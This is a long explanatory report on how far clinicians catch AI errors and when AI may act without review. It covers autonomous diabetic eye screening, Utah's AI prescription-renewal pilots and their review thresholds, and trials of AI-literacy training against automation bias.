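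Supporters of substantive validation might point to outcome trials such as MASAI, which tested the pair and provides better evidence about screening than any experiment with planted errors. But such a trial measures joint accuracy only with the software working as it did during the trial. It does not estimate c separately, so its results cannot be used to predict what will happen if the software deteriorates and the radiologists have to notice. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch malfunctions needs to test them with software that is making errors.

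Such a test would use one set of cases with known answers. Clinicians would judge the cases with and without the AI, in random order and some weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The evaluators would also score the AI alone on the same set. They would plant some wrong outputs, make the tool worse partway through, and report c and w separately for junior and senior staff.

Some guidance is moving in this direction. Strong and colleagues note that one of the FDA's guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices concerns the performance of the human-AI team. In drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose that companies rate an AI system's risk before counting any protection from human review, and then validate that review as part of the workflow. Under this proposal, a company could not call a system low-risk just because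 a person signs off on its output.

Testing clinicians and AI together would take fewer resources than an outcome trial. Duke Health in North Carolina manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation. If clinicians reviewed 320 cases for each of 100 tools, at two minutes a case, the work would take about 1,070 hours, less than one person's working year. Separate estimates for junior and senior staff would double that, and the hospital would have to repeat some tests when vendors changed their software. A smaller hospital could begin with the tools whose errors would do the most harm and whose outputs its clinicians cannot check independently.

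## The case for letting tested systems act without a clinician's review

A clinician's review can make a very accurate tool's results worse. In such cases, supporters of autonomous systems would drop the review for narrow tasks on which the system has been well tested, such as looking for one disease in one kind of photograph.

The argument for letting tested systems act alone is strongest for patients who cannot easily reach a doctor. Suppose 100 people with an eye disease live far from a specialist who would detect it in 95 of them. If only half make the journey, the specialist finds about 48 cases. A machine at the local clinic that detects 87% of cases would find 87 if everyone used it. If a doctor has to approve every result and no doctor is nearby, some of these people will get no result.

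### An eye test that issues its own results

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment can save people's sight if doctors find the damage early, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software recommends that the patient either see an eye specialist or be tested again in 12 months.

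Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the reference standard by grading wider, more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. It cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of about 90%. Both figures exceeded the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

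The software still missed the disease in 25 people, who were told to come back in a year without a clinician checking the result. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many of them would otherwise have had an examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 young people. All 81 offered the autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of the 83 referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. This is good evidence that autonomous testing improves access to screening, although neither trial measured whether anyone kept their sight.

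The 2018 trial also tested the training of the staff who used the device. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes got usable images from 96% of participants after four hours of standardised instruction. The nurses whom Beede and colleagues observed in Thailand had much more trouble, though with a different system. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires the manufacturer to provide a training programme and test how the programme affects users' performance.

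A clinic's training register is therefore useful evidence here, because it shows that staff have had the kind of preparation that worked in the trial. The course teaches them to take a good photograph but not to notice when the software has missed a diseased eye, which the clinic does not rely on them to do.

### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Utah is trying autonomous AI on a task where right answers are harder to define. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products under supervision. In October 2025 the office, the state's licensing division and the company Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement to let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The pilot began in January 2026.

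The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All three parties signed it, though it is titled a draft. The licensing division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on them. Patients kept their right to sue, and either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

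The waiver covers only state law. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The makers of the eye test had to show the FDA a trial of the exact task before they could sell the test. Doctronic's proposal to Utah relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Those consultations involved treating new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug.

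The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes the case for access. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites research associating about 125,000 US deaths a year with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of that problem to friction in getting a prescription. His examples include people who cannot afford their medicine, but a faster renewal would not help them.

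### How a renewal works

The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside service verifies their identity.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, from which the AI reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The AI checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
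4. It asks why the patient takes the drug, how well it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It either recommends renewal or escalates the request to a physician licensed in Utah.

The AI must escalate a case if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or conflicting information, or if the case is complex or falls outside guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians if they have doubts.

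The original list had about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances and injections. The office says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the signed list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the office notes in its own memo that kidney tests are relevant to patients who take it.

### The count of 250 reviews

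The agreement has three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company would check only 10% of cases in phase two.

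Sources also differ on when phase one ends. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported in January, citing Politico, that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement set the threshold at the first 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state later changed the rule. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The Axios figure matches this later rule.

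This change makes the test much harder to pass by luck. The signed list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the state uses those classes as its groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the drugs reach phase two. Under the old rule, the first 250 patients might have included only five who took blood thinners.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it does not set a minimum rate of agreement.

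### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought 69% of those escalations were right and 31% were too cautious.

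Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. Physicians would approve 655 of these and hold back 65 for more information. Of the 280 requests that the AI escalated, physicians would think 193 needed their attention and 87 did not. A fully autonomous version would still send more than a quarter of its patients to a doctor, though Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The extra approvals would come from the cases the AI now finds hardest, so the 91% figure might not apply to them.

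A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had held back. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. This method could only raise that percentage, because the second physician did not review the renewals that the first had approved and might have objected to some of them. If the AI had acted alone, about 22 of the 720 renewals would have gone to patients even though neither physician was ready to approve them.

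Utah had little evidence of harm or of benefit. After about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor to moderate risk at most. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician was still approving every renewal then, so the lack of incidents is mostly evidence about the AI and the physicians together.

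### Agreement and correctness

Doctronic wanted to reach the next phase, and its own physicians did the reviews that produced the score. They may have been honest, but a careful evaluator would have used doctors with no stake in the result.

Independent doctors could still agree with the AI and be wrong. In the five-month data, physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since their last visit, and the patient does not know or forgets to mention it. The AI recommends another 90 days of the same drug. The physician sees the same answers and approves, and the state would record this as agreement. The office's memo lists many things a prescription record may lack, including recent test results, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, and a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

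Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may also accept it too readily, as clinicians did in many of the experiments with planted errors. Some disagreements are the physician's mistake. In most of the cases sent to a second physician, the second thought the first had not needed more information.

A very safe system and a fairly dangerous one can have the same agreement rate with physicians. If a system recommends 1,000 renewals, all of them safe, and physicians needlessly question 90, agreement is 91%. If instead 60 of the 1,000 are unsafe, and physicians catch 30 of those and needlessly question 60 safe ones, agreement is still 91%, but 30 patients get a drug they should not have.

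The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This sensible comparison suggests that the AI behaves much like another of Doctronic's doctors. It cannot reveal mistakes that the AI and the reviewers all make because they lack the same laboratory result.

A better reference standard would come from independent physicians who had the patient's full medical record and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Evaluators could mix renewals from ordinary clinics with the AI's, without labelling them. The state would then learn how often each source makes mistakes and could judge the AI against the care patients get now.

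### What 250 error-free cases can rule out

Even with a perfect reference standard, 250 cases are too few to show that errors are rare. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An AI that makes 12 mistakes per 1,000 renewals has about a 5% chance (0.988²⁵⁰) of completing the 250 cases in phase one without an error. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff, so a clean record in phase one rules out error rates above about 1.2%. When error rates are small, the limit after n error-free cases is about 3/n, as it was for the syringes tested for sterility. This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show an error rate below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 error-free cases.

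| Error-free cases | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this would allow in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one under the signed agreement) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean record in 250 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as about 2.4%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 6,000 cases. The result also applies only to the mix of patients in the sample. For the five imagined patients on blood thinners, a clean record would not rule out an error rate of 45%, so it helps to count each group separately.

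The significance of a 1.2% error rate depends on how serious the errors are. Most errors would probably be trivial for an antihistamine, but one in 83 could be unacceptable for a blood thinner. Human doctors may not have a lower error rate when they renew prescriptions, and the pilot's published figures do not include a comparison with ordinary clinics.

Phase three could eventually supply the missing cases. If physicians reviewed 10% of renewals, the total number of reviewed cases would reach 3,000 after another 17,500 renewals. If they reviewed 5%, it would take another 35,000. By then, most of those patients would have received their drugs without a review.

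### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust doses, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing a prescription without these checks could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

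Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they said the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every refill. That is a fair defence of phase one, but it does not support moving to the later phases, in which the AI would send refills to the pharmacy without that review.

The office gave a better defence of the later phases in its memo. Doctors covering for colleagues often work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, based on the patient's record at the pharmacy. The AI asks patients more questions than they would get through some of these routes, and critics who compare it with a careful doctor who has the full record may be comparing it with care that many patients do not get.

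The office admitted that this defence is incomplete. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing records also matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot targets. But the office decided against requiring full records because that would exclude many of the patients it hoped to help. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that the company record the reason if they declined both.

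Outside criticism improved the pilot. Before launch, clinical experts removed several medicines from the drug list but left in flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed removing it, and Doctronic can no longer renew it. The office also proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, and a physician visit after about 90 days.

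The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to the licensing board in June, objecting that agreement rates alone do not show a tool is safe to use independently. Before any AI renews prescriptions autonomously, the college wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether it misses important problems, causes medication errors, or treats some groups of patients worse than others. The college also wants physicians to keep reviewing renewals as they happen, because a refill request may be the first sign that a patient is getting worse.

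A longer trial could answer the demand for evidence, but the objection about losing contact with patients would apply even if the AI made no errors about the drug. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes Michelle Mello's critique, including her concern that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. The pilot's defenders reply that patients can have only a limited number of AI renewals before they must see a clinician, in person or by video. This limit helps if patients keep the appointment, but a patient with no doctor may run out of medicine, as they would have before.

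### The expansion of October 2026

Utah has expanded the programme despite these objections. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three new pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review.

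Nolla Health's acne system goes further than Doctronic's because it diagnoses patients and starts treatment. The state has limited the risk by letting the AI prescribe only certain creams and gels and requiring it to turn away or escalate children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Legion Health, which joined the programme earlier, renews prescriptions for conditions such as depression and anxiety, under terms listed in a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet.

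| Company | Task | Review before the AI can act first | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% in the next 1,000 |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for acne | Hundreds of cases, two physicians each | At least 95%, with no missed safety exclusions |

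Doctronic's five-month figure of 91% would not have met the requirement for either of the other companies, and the 97% from two reviewers would not have met Legion's. The comparison is rough because the companies may define agreement differently, but with a numerical threshold outsiders can at least see whether a system has passed. Even Legion could pass with four disagreements in 250 requests, and if all four were the AI's mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%.

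The state has also dealt with one of the main criticisms by bringing in outside evaluators. For the new care pathway pilots, auditing firms and academic health organisations are to examine decision logs and stress-test the safeguards (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two Utah health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Independent auditors can check that a company has counted honestly, but they will also need patients' full records and later outcomes to find the errors that the AI and its reviewers share.

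Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after its launch, so the pilot had produced no evidence about renewals that take effect before a physician sees them. The pilot's initial term ran until October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to continue it after that.

### Licensing an AI like a doctor

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks an AI should have to meet standards similar to those for human doctors, but he does not oppose AI prescribing. He told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". According to TechTarget, he called in a Health Affairs article for common standards to decide when such a system is ready to practise.

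Utah is considering a version of this idea. In slides for its licensing board, the state sketched a model in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police the AI as it polices doctors. Phase one of the Doctronic pilot already resembles a residency, since a qualified physician checks each decision, but there is no equivalent of the examination that a human doctor has to pass first.

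An examination designed for doctors may not suit an AI. Examiners can ask a doctor a few hundred questions and infer much about what else the doctor knows, because someone who can manage a difficult case of heart failure can nearly always manage an easy one. That inference is less reliable for an AI, which may answer hard questions well but fail on a simple case that is worded unusually. A licence for an AI would therefore need to name the tasks and the software version that examiners had tested.

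But examiners can also test an AI far more thoroughly than a person. Software could work through 3,000 simulated patients in a day or so, which no human candidate could do. Examiners could include patients who forget to mention a pregnancy, take two blood thinners, or have failing kidneys, and count how many the AI would wrongly approve. The AI would still need supervised work with real patients afterward, since simulated ones may be easier to understand.

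Licensing rules would be harder to enforce against an AI than against a doctor. When a state suspends one doctor's licence, that doctor's patients can usually find another. Suspending an AI's licence would stop its service for every patient on the same day, including those who had used it because they had no doctor. A state that licensed such a system would need a plan for refilling these patients' prescriptions during a suspension.

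## Whether training clinicians helps them catch AI errors

Outside a few pilots such as Utah's, clinicians still have to check an AI system's output, and hospitals often prepare them for this with a course. Researchers have tested hundreds of clinicians who took such a course but have rarely compared them with similar clinicians who did not. The evidence that a course helps clinicians catch AI errors is therefore much weaker than one would expect from the number of studies.

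### What the courses teach

Courses with similar names can have little in common. LUMS, a university in Lahore, Pakistan, gave physicians 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to judge their answers. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) used a 90-minute recorded online course. It covered AI in diagnosis, treatment and triage, touched on privacy, and told physicians to examine the reasoning behind an answer before accepting it.

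*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) studied nurses at a Romanian hospital and counted them as trained if they had received at least four hours of instruction on the AI Act, data protection law and hospital policy. A nurse could learn from this training how to document an alert without learning how often the alerts are wrong.

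Some teachers have students practise on AI output. In *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, Colson and Ballard (2026) want medical students to break an AI's answer into single claims and verify each one. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes an exercise in which new medical students criticise ten ChatGPT answers and get individual feedback on the references they cite. The exercise is close to a test of whether students can spot errors, because they all work on the same ten answers and the teachers know beforehand what a good critique should find.

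Tzortzatou Nanopoulou suspects that few hospitals assess clinicians' AI literacy before introducing a tool. The Romanian hospital, for example, recorded its training in an attendance register.

### Four effects a course can have

A course might change how often clinicians consult a tool, how much they benefit when it is right, how often they notice that it is wrong, or how closely they follow the hospital's procedure. Improving one of these can worsen another. For example, a course that persuades doctors that AI is excellent will probably make them use it more and, if the tool is good, raise their average score, but it may also make them slower to question a bad answer.

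Average accuracy can rise even when a model leads some physicians into errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions without and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and abandoned it in the other 35.4% of cases.

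Physicians were much more likely to follow advice that came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. With a citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, and resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. Teaching doctors to prefer answers with citations could therefore make them worse at catching errors, unless the training also got them to read the sources.

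### Trained physicians with and without GPT-4o

Researchers at LUMS ran two randomised trials with physicians who had taken the 20-hour course. One tested access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, reports that 58 licensed physicians completed this trial. They had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use the usual online resources, and some could also consult GPT-4o.

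For each vignette, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their preferred diagnosis and up to three next steps. Experts scored the answers from 0 to 100%. The group with GPT-4o averaged 71% and the other group 43%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each vignette.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, but the physicians did better in 31% of cases. According to Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, those cases involved red flags and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed.

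The trial measured how access to GPT-4o affected physicians who had already been trained to evaluate AI output. Akhtar (2025) had registered this design in advance in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, with at least ten hours of training for every participant. LUMS presents the study as evidence that such training is essential, but the trial cannot show that because both groups took the course. The gain from GPT-4o could have been just as large if the course had taught the physicians nothing.

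### The comparison with untrained American physicians

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial in which access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians. This trial might seem to supply the missing comparison, because it gave its 50 physicians no course and scored them in much the same way as the other trial. Of the 50, 29 had never used a language model, had used one once, or used one less than monthly.

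| | With the AI model | Usual resources only | AI model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: no course, GPT-4 (medians) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Lahore: 20-hour course, GPT-4o (means) | 71% | 43% | about 83% |

The AI added 2 points for untrained American physicians and 28 for trained Pakistani physicians, but the difference may not be due to training. Nearly all of it comes from the groups without AI, where the Americans scored much higher and so had less to gain. With AI, the untrained Americans scored slightly higher than the trained Pakistanis. The trials also used different models and different physicians, and perhaps cases of different difficulty.

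Goh and colleagues also checked whether experience with language models mattered in their own trial. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 5 points among physicians who used them at least monthly and had no estimated effect among the rest, but both estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference. They suggested that training in prompting might help, because their own carefully designed prompts had produced much better answers from the same model. Better prompts could make errors rarer, but doctors would still have to notice those that remained.

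### Trained physicians and planted errors

The other Lahore trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested detection more directly. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed the 20-hour course diagnosed six vignettes in 75 minutes. The researchers offered half of them GPT-4o's original recommendations and the other half versions with deliberate errors in three of the vignettes.

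The registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, indicates that trained doctors were meant to be able to identify the errors. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group used them.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For choosing the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores in the preprint were 90.5% and 76.1%.

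These averages understate the damage, because the group with flawed advice also had three vignettes with sound advice. If they scored 84.9% on those three, as the other group did overall, they must have averaged about 62% on the three with errors:

(84.9 + 61.7) / 2 = 73.3

That is a drop of about 23 points on the cases where the advice was wrong. Physicians who never opened the recommendations could not have been misled by them, so the drop among those who opened them was probably larger.

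*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites this trial as evidence that "even AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias". That is true, since some trained physicians were misled. But the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course reduced the harm from the errors, had no effect, or increased the harm by making physicians trust GPT-4o more. The two Lahore trials could be cited for opposite conclusions about whether training works, although neither measured its effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same group's later trial of warnings, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

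The planted-error trial also had no group without AI, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). It compared bad advice with good advice, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. The flawed recommendations lowered these physicians' scores if they would have scored 80% unaided, but raised them if they would have scored 60%, even though the tool was wrong half the time. The unaided score of 43% in the access trial is weak evidence for the second possibility, because the physicians were different and the vignettes may have been too.

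### Wrong information from any source

In a reply to the planted-error trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that "automation bias" does not fully explain the results, because any inaccurate information harms clinical reasoning. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result is also more likely to misdiagnose the patient, and excessive trust in machines does not explain that error. The experiment in which wrong advice did similar damage whether it came from an AI or a human expert supports their argument.

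The dispute affects what a course should teach. If doctors accept wrong advice because it came from a computer, lessons on how language models fail could help. If a wrong suggestion steers their thinking whatever its source, they may learn more by practising how to check any suggestion against the patient's symptoms and test results.

Some of the errors that researchers attribute to AI would have happened without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment in which an AI suggested diagnoses during simulated consultations. Some doctors saw the suggestions, while for others the software ran unseen in the background. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who didn't see it. Without the second group,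 researchers would have attributed all 29 errors to the AI. The comparison suggests that seeing the suggestion might account for only about 16 percentage points of the 57%, and even that gap could be due to chance.

Researchers can get a baseline for physicians' unaided performance with little extra work. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians each judged four to six difficult sepsis cases and saw AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. On the cases without advice, they picked the best treatment 47% of the time. One extra case per physician, without AI advice, would have given the planted-error trial a similar baseline.

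### Scores before and after a course

Qunaibi and colleagues gave 326 physicians from 39 countries similar tests of clinical decisions before and after their short course. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share reaching the 80% pass mark rose from 6% to 59%. But the physicians could use ChatGPT only in the second test. If ChatGPT alone would have scored 85%, a physician who copied its every answer would have passed without learning anything.

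Qunaibi and colleagues think the improvement is unlikely to come from the AI alone, partly because untrained physicians gained so little in the trial by Goh and colleagues. That argument has the same weakness as the comparison with Lahore. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the AI. They left out an untrained group because they expected volunteers to drop out if they had to take two long tests without getting the course. Even with the course on offer, only 326 of 1,665 eligible physicians finished.

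The course and the test also made physicians more trusting of AI. The share who believed that AI was right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment nearly tripled. The added trust may have been justified, but the researchers did not plant errors to test whether the physicians had become easier to mislead.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of that risk. It describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. The lecture did not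 fully protect them, but nobody knows how many would have got worse without it.

In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) asked final-year students to judge ten answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, five of which were known to be wrong. A later paper, *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, reports that the students were 56% accurate in identifying the errors. Guessing would have given 50% if each judgement was a choice between right and wrong. The later paper says that this was "even with such training", but Waldock and colleagues had surveyed students about which earlier lessons they drew on and did not test a course.

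### Following the hospital's procedure

The Romanian study did compare trained and untrained staff. Tănase and colleagues examined how 87 nurses had documented alerts from software that warns when patients are deteriorating. Auditors reviewed ten alerts per nurse and checked whether the nurse had recorded verifying the output, named the tool and its version, noted telling the patient where the rules required it, reported implausible outputs, and kept patient data out of unapproved tools. To pass, a nurse had to meet all five criteria every time.

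Of the 37 nurses with training, 26 passed (70%), compared with 18 of the 50 without (36%). Chance does not easily explain a gap that large, but the hospital had not assigned the training at random, and more conscientious nurses may have been more likely to take it. When the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike, the trained nurses' odds of passing were still about twice as high, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

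This is reasonable evidence that nurses who take a course on the rules tend to follow them, but it doesn't show much about whether they catch bad alerts. A nurse who believed every alert would have found no implausible ones to report, and may have passed for that reason. Tănase and colleagues say they measured agreement with one hospital's procedure, and they do not claim that the procedure is a general standard of safe use.

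### Trials that randomised the training

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to take or skip an AI literacy course and then tested them on known AI errors. The nearest equivalent is *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), a study of 36 Estonian school students. A randomly chosen group read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the others read only a general introduction. All of them then worked through eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

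Students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few students the true effect could range from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. They also rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The text may have made them more suspicious of all of ChatGPT's recommendations without making them better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

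Across both groups, students rejected wrong recommendations 69 times but solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases. Similarly, a clinician who correctly distrusts an AI's diagnosis still has to work out what is wrong with the patient.

Judging a 20-hour course by a text that students read in about four minutes would be unfair. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out necessary information.

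| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop group became warier of weak prompts but hardly warier of good ones, and a hospital would want this kind of selective doubt. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But the school had assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved, so a hospital that evaluates a course by asking participants how confident they feel could easily be misled.

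Simple warnings have produced mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, students acting as clinicians classified tissue samples, and telling them about the AI's error rate reduced the bias they picked up from it. TRR 318, a German research project, found in experiments with geometric shapes that urging people to distrust AI advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. A course that gives clinicians the measured error rate of their own tool therefore seems more promising than one that tells them to be sceptical. None of these experiments tested people with medical knowledge, who may respond differently.

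### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of medicine

Training in medicine might protect patients better than training in AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* describes an experiment in which physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with help from an invented AI that was right 86% of the time. They were told nothing about the AI beforehand. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate with its help. Medical students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right.

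Clinical experience offers only limited protection, though. Sánchez reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists were correct 81% of the time when the AI made good suggestions and 25% of the time when it made bad ones, almost as low as the rate for beginners.

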